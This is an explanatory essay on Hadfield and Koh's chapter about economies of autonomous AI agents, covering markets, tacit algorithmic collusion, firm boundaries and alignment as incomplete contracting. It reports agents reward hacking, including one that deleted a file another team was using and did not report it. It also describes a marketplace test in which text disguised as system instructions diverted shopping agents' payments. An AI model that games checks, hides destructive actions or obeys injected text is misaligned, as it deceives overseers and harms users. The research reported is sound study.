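# Hadfield and Koh's "An Economy of AI Agents": markets, firms and institutions for autonomous agents

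## What the chapter is, and why it does not treat AI agents as stand-ins for people

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is a survey chapter by Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Koh, an economist at MIT. Its subject is an economy in which AI systems buy, sell, bargain and work for people with little supervision. The questions are ones economists ask of any economy: how prices form, how large firms grow, what legal rules trade needs. The authors posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv at the start of September 2025 and completed a revision on 16 December 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The chapter is the fifth of sixteen in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) edited for the University of Chicago Press. (The NBER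 cites the book as 2025; the printed edition carries the date 2026.)

The chapter contains no new theorems or data. Hadfield and Koh want to stimulate research rather than to be comprehensive, and they leave labour markets and growth to others. Much of the text therefore describes something that might happen and then points to a relevant model, so readers have to keep track of whether a given sentence is conjecture or describes a model.

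Here, an AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and uses tools to carry it out with little human oversight. A common example, from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is the instruction to "go make $1 million" on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. Without being told each step, the agent has to pick a product, find a supplier, agree terms, set a price, pay for advertising, handle returns and change its plan if the first product doesn't sell. A chatbot given the same instruction produces advice that a person then has to act on. A pricing algorithm does act without a person, but it only sets prices based on rivals' prices or recent sales, after someone else has chosen the shop, the product and the goal.

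Hadfield and Koh do not always keep to this distinction. They later use "independent AI agents" for the programs in some well-known pricing experiments. Several of those programs are narrow pricing algorithms, so some of the evidence about agents comes from simpler software.

### The shortcut, and the reasons for refusing it

"An Economy of AI Agents" does not simply put AI agents in place of people in existing models of consumers and firms, although the two have similarities. Developers build AI systems to optimise, which means choosing the action that does best on some objective, such as winning at Go or finishing a piece of code, given the available information. Economists model people in much the same way. The language models underneath today's agents have also learned from economics textbooks, and in some experiments they choose as the textbooks say a rational person would. When they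 depart from the textbooks, they sometimes make the same mistakes as humans.

Hadfield and Koh accept most of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that evidence on how agents behave is thin and quickly goes out of date as models change (in September they gave the speed of change as a separate reason). They add that nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising, and that small departures from human behaviour can have large effects when agents deal with people and with one another.

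The best evidence for relabelling comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They drew up 500 outcomes, put them in pairs to 23 language models, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The only permitted answers were "A" and "B". They asked in both orders and repeatedly, which gave a probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y. To these probabilities they fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

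P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal averages give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one combined standard deviation gives about 84%. If no set of utilities fits the choices well, the choices don't follow a consistent ranking.

The fit improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and then z over x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions without listing options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

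Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less consistency when they gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values and changed only the presentation: answer options in ascending or descending order, replies by number or in words. Reversing the order of the options could shift a model's answers more than people's answers typically differ by nationality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries whose human answers were used for comparison.

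They also reran the *Utility Engineering* test that found GPT-4o values human lives differently by country, with one Japanese life valued about the same as ten American lives. A ranking of countries appeared again on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison among 11 countries.

That result does not quite refute the earlier finding. A model trained to avoid ranking human lives would give the same answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Both findings can be true, because the two teams varied different things. The first team kept the format fixed, averaged over the order of the options, and found that the choices were consistent, while the second changed the format and found that the choices changed too. This instability seems the more troubling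 result for an economy, because a shopping agent will see the same two kettles in many different page layouts. However, a purchase is a forced choice, so answering "no preference" would not help the agent decide which kettle to buy. Neither team studied purchases, and both used models that developers have since replaced. The verdict of "insufficient evidence" is modest and fair.

In the September version, Hadfield and Koh also addressed a separate question, whether a model can do the economics at all. They wrote that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model as of 2024, "only scored 33% better than guessing", but cut the figure in December. It comes from *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), which tested 14 models on 49 skills, from addition to finding the best reply in a game. GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote the multiple-choice questions from the researchers' templates, and it got 63.6% of them right.

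The 33% score corrects for guessing, but Raman and colleagues describe the correction in two ways that do not agree. Their definition divides the margin over guessing by the guessing rate, which fits the September wording. In discussing the results, they say the model closes a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers. Both descriptions imply the same accuracy on a question with two options, but with three options the definition implies about 44% right and the discussion about 55%.

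Either way, the figure is out of date. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and just asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning raised its score on one test of bias from 0.079 to 0.508. Current models routinely reason before answering. Even a perfect score would not justify relabelling, because the questions supply the goal, and where money is at stake only risk-neutral answers count as right. The questions therefore test whether a model can pursue a goal it has been given, and can't show what it pursues when nobody has given it one.

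### A reward function as an incomplete contract

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and of knowing whether it does. Hadfield and Koh treat it as a problem that contract lawyers already know. The idea goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield wrote with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

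A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Ideally, the principal would write a contract that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can do this. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A contract that doesn't specify in advance what should happen in every situation is called incomplete, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

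A designer who trains an AI system writes something similar, a reward function that scores what the system does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to drive in circles, hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

Contracts and reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Neither drafters nor designers can think of everything, and both stop when further thought isn't worth the effort. Drafters also omit what a court could not verify, much as designers omit what no known training method can teach. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties plan to renegotiate or the designer plans to revise the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so the sensible question is how to design well despite them.

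The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a principal can measure only part of a job, paying heavily for that part draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid by test scores teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a developer who rewards a self-driving car heavily for speed may get a car that is worse at letting other drivers merge, and may do better to reward speed less than the technology allows.

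The analogy fails at the next step. An employer might pay a worker for each box she carries across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase turns up in her path, she walks round it, because otherwise a court might award damages, the employer might fire her, word would get about, and she would feel ashamed. Both sides knew this when they made the deal, so they could risk such a short contract. A robot trained on the same terms goes straight into the vase, because nothing outside the reward function affects its choice.

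Another difference is that a human agent has her own interests, while an AI system starts with whatever goal its designer supplied. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the supplied goal differs from the intended one, because the system can then score well at the human's expense. They propose, as a conjecture, building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and that count such condemnation as a loss.

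Surely not all of this carries over from a box-moving robot to a language model. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has processed many mentions of vases and can usually explain why one shouldn't break them. But it can know a norm without giving it weight. Hadfield and Koh point to an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who gave a language model extra training on one narrow habit, writing code with security holes. Afterward, the model recommended hiring an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse, which it had not done before the extra training.

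This seems to be the strongest part of the case against treating AI agents as stand-ins for people. A human programmer who learns to cut corners on security does not usually start recommending contract killers, and the standard models of people do not account for this kind of change.

### Small differences in a crowd

In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing behaviour, given what the others do. Hadfield and Koh warn that slight differences between humans and AI agents can grow in equilibrium. They give no worked example, so this one is invented. Suppose each of many sellers does best by charging $10 plus nine tenths of the average price the others charge. The only equilibrium price is $100, since 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. If AI agents price the same way but habitually add one dollar, the price settles at $110, since 11 + 0.9 × 110 = 110. The market price rises by ten times the added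 dollar, a difference that someone testing a single agent might dismiss as noise.

In general, a shared quirk of size e moves the market by e / (1 − b), where b is how strongly each seller responds to the rest. If sellers cut their prices when others raise theirs, with b at −0.9, a one-dollar quirk moves the market by only 53 cents. Quirks that differ at random from agent to agent would mostly cancel out. So the warning holds for only some markets, and testing agents one at a time can't show which. Hadfield and Koh found few tests of agents in groups when they wrote.

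### The coming decade

Hadfield and Koh expected that agents able to carry out long and complex tasks might spread through the economy "in the coming decade". On the technical side, that now looks cautious. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan 2025), the comment that follows the chapter in the volume, cites a benchmark that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The leading models had reached two hours by mid-2025, and the figure was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about eleven hours by December 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has roughly held, at least in programming, where the AI companies have concentrated their efforts.

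Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that ability is what will hold agents back. He ranks five hurdles from easiest to hardest: explaining the task to the agent, making sure it really tries, having it succeed once others react, getting it the information it needs, and persuading partners, customers and regulators to let it act. For the sake of argument, he assumes the first two are solved, though they include most of what Hadfield and Koh think is unsolved.

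He is persuasive on the remaining hurdles. A farmer in 1885 could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered far more for output, but they took decades because they needed new ploughs, mechanics, grain silos, rural power grids and often bigger farms. An agent that can run a web shop for a week still needs a supplier who will accept its order, and the supplier will want to know who pays if the agent doesn't.

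## AI agents as buyers, sellers and bargainers

Hadfield and Koh use the first welfare theorem to judge a market in which agents do much of the buying and selling. According to the theorem, if nobody alone can influence prices and there is a market for everything people care about, trade leaves no way to reallocate goods that would make one person better off without making another worse off. Shopping agents should bring real markets closer to that ideal, because they can compare prices with very little effort. But nobody can write down everything they want, just as nobody can write a complete contract, so an agent will sometimes choose what its principal would not, a gap that Hadfield and Koh call a wedge.

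Even if prices stay the same, the wedge leaves the buyer with a worse basket of goods, as if she had made the mistake herself. If enough agents err, their errors also shift demand, so prices stop reflecting what people want. For example, the price of coffee might rise only because a popular shopping agent over-orders it, and farmers would then plant more coffee than people want.

Hadfield and Koh argue that the second distortion disappears if markets are large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and if agents' mistakes are independent of one another and average zero. The conditions on mistakes are harder to meet than they sound.

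### When mistakes cancel out

Take independence first. Suppose each agent's spending on a good is typically off by 10%. Across 10,000 buyers with independent errors, the average error is typically 10% / √10,000, or 0.1%. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical average error is instead

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the individual error and n the number of buyers. With ρ at 0.25 this comes to about 5%, and adding a million buyers hardly changes it. Since many shoppers would presumably use the same few models, some correlation seems likely.

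The chapter doesn't spell out that the condition of mistakes averaging zero has to apply to the quantities that agents buy, rather than to their valuations. Suppose 80% of buyers value a good at $8, 20% value it at $2, and the price is $5. Without mistakes, 80% buy. Now suppose every agent misjudges its principal's valuation by $4, up or down with equal probability. In the first group, half the agents value the good at $12 and buy, and half value it at $4 and don't. In the second group, half value it at $6 and buy. The errors in valuation average zero, but demand falls from 80% to 50%, however many buyers there are, because the errors stop 40% from buying and lead only 10% to buy who otherwise wouldn't.

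There is some evidence that shopping agents err in the same direction. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and an order that missed any of these counted as worthless. The shopping agents had to search, question sellers, weigh offers and pay. They ran on models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

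When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents searched for themselves, going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

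That description goes slightly beyond the data. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. The figures also record the order in which offers arrived, not how much better the later ones were. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. Still, models from several companies shared the habit, so their choices were not independent. Adding more buyers would not average out the bias, and sellers would have reason to spend on faster replies rather than better food. The size of the advantage may well have changed since, because the models are now more than a year old and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the search test. The simulation also didn't include anyone learning from a bad purchase.

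Sellers can also cause shared errors on purpose. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, or descriptions containing text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the business that used them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to exploit shopping agents' biases in ways that harmed consumers.

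### Mistakes that lower prices

A wedge can also help buyers. If the same buyers face a monopolist with no costs, it can sell to 80% of them at $8 and earn $6.40 per potential buyer, or sell to everyone at $2 and earn only $2 per buyer. It therefore charges $8, and the buyers gain nothing. If all the agents refuse any price above $5, even though most of their principals would rather pay $6 than go without, the monopolist's best price falls to $5. It still sells to 80% of the buyers, and each of them gains $3. This works only if enough agents refuse together, so correlated errors help here. If the good cost $6 to make, though, the same refusal would end the trade.

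Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin with a similar result. The AI system in that model only recommends products, but it slants its recommendations to push the monopoly price down.

Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, show that the effect can go either way. Their model is about persuasive advertising, but an agent that overvalues a product would shift demand in much the same way. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and without manipulation the monopolist charges 0.5. Someone who wants to help buyers can raise the valuations of people who would not otherwise buy to exactly a lower target price. The extra sales lead the monopolist to cut its price to about 0.27.

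The monopolist earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by charging 0.5, so a price of 0.27 is worthwhile only if at least 93% of people buy. Only 73% value the good that highly, so about a fifth of buyers pay more than it is worth to them, and their purchases keep the price low for everyone else. If the seller controls the manipulation instead, the price rises to about 0.82. Whether buyers get a good deal therefore depends on who shapes the agents, and a seller or an advertising-funded platform would have obvious reasons to want that control.

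*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) assumes that the agent always picks the product that is best for the buyer. If prices on the platform then fall, no buyer is worse off than without AI. With an assistant that only suggests comparisons, buyers can be worse off even at lower prices, because a new comparison can lead them to a worse purchase.

The September version also cites a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If the market can't reliably tell fast-copying machines from useful ones, the copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. Liang (2025) proves in *Artificial Intelligence Clones* that when personalities have enough dimensions, meeting two people in person gives a better expected match than searching any number of imperfect AI copies of people.

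### High prices without an agreement

Another worry is that sellers' agents will keep prices above the competitive level without anyone having agreed to it. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs can do this without exchanging messages.

They simulated two sellers with a unit cost of 1. If each seller charges whatever is best for itself given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.92. Each seller used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from every price in every situation. The situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices make 225 situations. After each period the program revises one entry, for the situation s it was in and the price p it charged:

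new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. The program usually picked the price with the highest entry and occasionally tried one at random, less often over time. Nothing in these rules referred to cooperation, yet prices settled well above 1.47. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reran the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, and prices ended on average two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

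The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did (recounted in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

Economists disagree about the cause. Calvano and his co-authors concluded that the programs learn to punish undercutting. If the experimenter forces one program to undercut for a single period, the other cuts its price too, and then both raise their prices again, much as a cartel might punish a member that cheats. Hadfield and Koh discuss another explanation at greater length, which is insufficient exploration. The programs stop trying some strategies too early and never learn that undercutting would be profitable.

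For these simple programs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make a strong case against the punishment explanation. They found the same price cut and recovery in 98% of pairs, but forcing a program to *raise* its price also led to a price cut in 94% of pairs. When they stopped the learning and matched each program with one it had not trained with, most of the collusion disappeared. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan for deviating would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, and the programs never tried it.

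*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It found that rewards and punishments persisted through more than tenfold changes in the learning settings, although one newer type of algorithm priced high whatever its rival did. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since both use the one-period undercut as a test and differ over whether passing it is enough. Regulators could look for and prohibit threats of punishment, but if the cause is poor exploration, they might do better to force programs to experiment or to break up established pairings. However, Calvano and his co-authors found that programs that keep learning partly recover their high prices with a new partner.

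Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which makes it hard for a real shop to use. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent received a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 periods, and its own notes from the previous period. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was a computer.

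Prices again ended above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to a monopoly's, while one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more units led to an average price of about 1.69. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. They had also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price, but inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered it by 0.038. The content of the plans therefore has a modest effect on prices.

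The GPT-4 result also held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72.

In other recent tests, prices depended heavily on the set-up. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found prices 22% above the competitive level when two patient agents built on DeepSeek-R1 faced each other. This fell to 10% when one agent considered only the short run, and to 7% when one saw less data about its rival. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The researchers suggest that variety among algorithms protects consumers.

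Lee got less comforting results from markets of four sellers that used the cheapest models from four companies. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices rose above the monopoly level. Mixing the companies' models did not reduce collusion on average.

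Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found weaker collusion with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt helped somewhat. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random worked best.

All of these language-model experiments use small artificial markets. They show that agents can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often this happens in real shops.

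### Choosing a tough agent

Someone who bargains through a representative can gain by choosing one who is less eager for a deal than she is. The economist Thomas Schelling made a version of this point in 1960. People have limited control over a human representative's preferences, but the owner of an AI agent can, at least in theory, set its preferences freely. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying this as a preference selection game, in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain.

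Bargaining through agents can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. In a simple example, two people have $10 to split, and each sets a minimum share for her agent without knowing the other's choice. If the minimums add up to $10 or less, as with $7 and $3, the agents make a deal and split anything left over. If they add up to more, as with $7 and $7, both people get nothing. Minimums of $10 and $10 also leave both with nothing, but they are an equilibrium because neither person can gain by lowering her minimum while the other's agent insists on the full $10.

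This outcome is possible, but the game doesn't predict it. Every pair of minimums that adds up to exactly $10 is also an equilibrium, including $5 and $5, and nothing in the game makes the bad one more likely. Insisting on $10 is also an odd choice, since it earns money only if the other side has set a minimum of $0. And real people can usually change an agent's instructions after a failed deal, which the game doesn't allow.

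Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees honoured the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

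Asking for a tough agent made little difference. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves, and buyers who wanted it paid no less than others. This slightly eases the worry about a race to the bottom, but the participants were colleagues selling each other items such as ping-pong balls, so they had little reason to start one.

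The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

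The participants were volunteers from one company, which sells both models, and the stakes were low. The price gaps may also be somewhat too large, because the stronger agents may have found better opportunities. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a clear case of a worse basket. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* that differences between agents will add up to more than differences between human negotiators do, because agents can bargain much more often.

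### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike people, programs that bargain might be able to show each other their intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what would happen if they could and called the result a program equilibrium.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Say two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two people who play once will both defect and get $1 each. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get $3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player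 who switched gets at most $1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once.

Today's agents are poorly suited to this. A large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict its behavior from them. Checking that two models are identical is easier, but the same model can behave differently under different hidden instructions. A trivial difference would also make two well-meaning agents fail the check. Each side also needs proof that the code it is shown is the code being run. Some computer scientists instead study agents that act on predictions of each other's behavior, but those predictions can be wrong.

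Cooperation between agents is not always desirable. Two sellers deciding whether to undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma too, and their customers are better off when the sellers defect by cutting prices. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a developer could sell agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Firms that bought these agents from the same developer would not have to agree on anything or even speak to each other.

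## AI agents inside firms

Every firm has to decide which tasks to do itself and which to buy from others. Buying involves the transaction costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. Doing the task inside the firm avoids most of these costs, but managers then have to pass on information, coordinate people and monitor their work. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase used this comparison to explain why firms exist and why they stop growing. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to the comparison when AI agents do much of the work.

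### The case for bigger firms

Firms have a strong reason to expand, since a firm without rivals can charge monopoly prices. Yet no single firm runs the whole economy, because coordinating and motivating people gets too expensive. Hadfield and Koh trace those costs to human limits. People pass on information slowly and know much that they can't put into words. Most would also rather not work, so firms have to guard against shirking (putting in less effort than agreed when effort is hard to observe). AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can, at least in principle, give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. If that works, firms that use agents could grow much larger and spread into more industries.

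One mechanism is a feedback loop in which agents' work produces records that the firm can use to train them further. The firm that produces the most therefore also learns the fastest, and each extra unit costs it less. Firms already learn from data, for example when they predict demand, but the gains from better prediction soon shrink. Hadfield and Koh expect the loop to last longer with agents, which keep improving on amounts of data that no person could absorb. A firm can also copy an improvement to all its agents. For example, a call centre with 1,000 AI agents could teach them a better way to handle refunds once, instead of training 1,000 people individually.

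This favours large firms only if they keep the data to themselves. If a firm rents its agents, the developer may also learn from the data and sell the improvement to the firm's rivals. Concentration would then appear among developers instead. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, another chapter of the same volume, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agent suppliers to become about as concentrated as model makers if suppliers must build their own models to succeed.

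The other mechanism affects the range of industries a firm covers. Hadfield and Koh describe Koh's 2023 model with Chen and Elliott, in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. As the cost of organisation falls in the model, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

A much simpler, invented example shows how a small change in costs could do this. Suppose each pair of capabilities in a firm allows it to sell a product worth $1 million, and getting the two teams to work together costs $1.1 million. Mergers would lose money, so every firm keeps to one capability. If the cost falls to $0.9 million, each pair earns $100,000. A firm with two capabilities has one pair and a firm with ten has 45. Each new capability adds more pairs than the last, so firms keep merging until one firm has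 every capability. The change is this abrupt only because every pair costs the same to combine. If some teams were much harder to combine than others, firms would grow in stages. In September Hadfield and Koh added a useful caveat, which they later cut, that large firms need not have market power or harm consumers.

### Cheaper markets

Agents should also make it cheaper for firms to deal with outsiders. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy from others.

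Whether agents make firms grow or shrink depends on how far they lower the cost of doing work inside the firm relative to the cost of buying it. If running its own payroll costs a firm 6 and buying the service costs 8, the firm does the work itself. If agents then cut the inside cost to 3 and the market cost to 2, the firm buys the service and shrinks, even though its inside cost has halved. If the market cost fell only to 4, the firm would keep doing the work itself. So firms may not grow even if agents coordinate as well as Hadfield and Koh suggest.

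AI agents may lower the cost of organizing work inside firms before they lower the cost of trading between firms. A firm's own agents don't have to prove to a stranger whom they represent, and the firm doesn't need a court to settle disputes among them. But this advantage would fade as the law adapted to agents, so it is a reason to expect larger firms for some years at most.

### Agents that cheat at work

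The idea that agents won't need monitoring is easier to test. Agents don't get bored, but they sometimes cheat, for example by making a broken program pass its tests without fixing it. Researchers call this reward hacking. To an employer it looks much like shirking, because the work only appears to be finished.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives much higher rates for two other models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team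 was still using and finished without reporting this.

The individual rates are rough because there were only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. This partly supports Hadfield and Koh, since developers can evidently build agents that rarely cheat. However, a firm has to test a model to find out how often it cheats, and testing is a form of monitoring.

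The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results from its cybersecurity tests. Every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. CyberScoop adds that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability, so firms can't wait for smarter models to solve the problem. Asking the agent doesn't help much either, since fewer than half of the models said breaking the rules was wrong when users challenged them.

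Hadfield and Koh also cite a 2022 experiment by Haupt and colleagues, in which AI systems that learn by trial and error cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. Like contracts between people, these will have gaps, and agents trained on a narrow goal may lack the shared norms that people use to fill them.

### Why firms may be slow to change

Bryan argues that even if agents were both capable and honest, firms would still need years to get most of the benefit, because of what he calls architecture. This means the relatively fixed features of an organisation and the society around it, such as reputations, managers' skills, communication norms and licensing rules. A worker can try out a chatbot alone, but using an agent to negotiate purchases or monitor performance requires changes to the organisation. Similarly, in Bryan's example, a farmer in 1885 couldn't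 have got the full benefit of a tractor without silos and mechanics.

Bryan gives the example of a carmaker whose agent has to find a supplier for a part. The agent needs to know what the rest of the company is trying to do, and some of that information has to come from people with reasons to hide it. A worker might play down how much the new part would speed up the job. Others will try to influence the choice because their careers depend on it. Bryan also asks whether the person who signs the contract should be liable for what it contains if agents draft one that runs to 20,000 pages and covers more contingencies than any human could understand.

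The three hurdles that Bryan ranks as hardest all depend on how others behave, so he wants firms to loosen their rules. For example, an IT department that reviews every program as if it were a major purchase will miss the chance to have agents write software for a single project.

One reply is that new organisations have no old architecture to change. Shahidi and colleagues expect some markets to be built around agents from the start while older markets adapt gradually, and the same could be true of firms. Unlike tractors, agents can also help with the reorganisation, for instance by writing the software that connects them to a firm's records. Some adoption has also been fast. Bryan himself notes that firms were already using coding agents in production in 2025, and Vaid (2026) writes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that the use of groups of agents rose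 sharply in 2026.

Programming may be a special case, though. A coding agent works on files the firm already owns, automatic tests check much of its output, and no supplier has to agree to anything. Fast adoption there follows from Bryan's argument. He is probably right that purchasing and hiring will change more slowly, at least in established firms. But his objection is about the pace of change and doesn't settle whether firms will end up larger or smaller.

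### Who should decide last

A firm that uses both people and agents must also decide who gets the final say. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) studies decisions that pass through several stages, each of which can correct errors and introduce new ones. The final say should go to the person or agent with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced.

Suppose half the invoices in a batch start out wrong. A human reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 12. An AI agent corrects 80% but spoils 10%, a ratio of 8. If the agent goes first, it cuts the error rate to 15%, and the human then leaves

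0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 10.25%

If the human goes first, the error rate falls to 22.5%, and the agent then leaves

0.225 × 0.20 + 0.775 × 0.10 = 12.25%

So the human should go last, even though the agent does better alone, because most invoices are already right by the final stage and it matters more not to spoil them. If a better agent spoils only 4% of correct invoices, its ratio rises to 20 and it should go last instead. That order leaves 7.6% of invoices wrong, compared with 9.2% if the human goes last.

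The starting error rate doesn't affect the choice. If c is the share of errors that each party corrects and n the share of right answers it spoils, the error rate with the agent last minus the error rate with the human last is

n(agent) × c(human) − n(human) × c(agent)

In the first example, this is 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.02, or two percentage points, regardless of how many invoices were wrong at the start.

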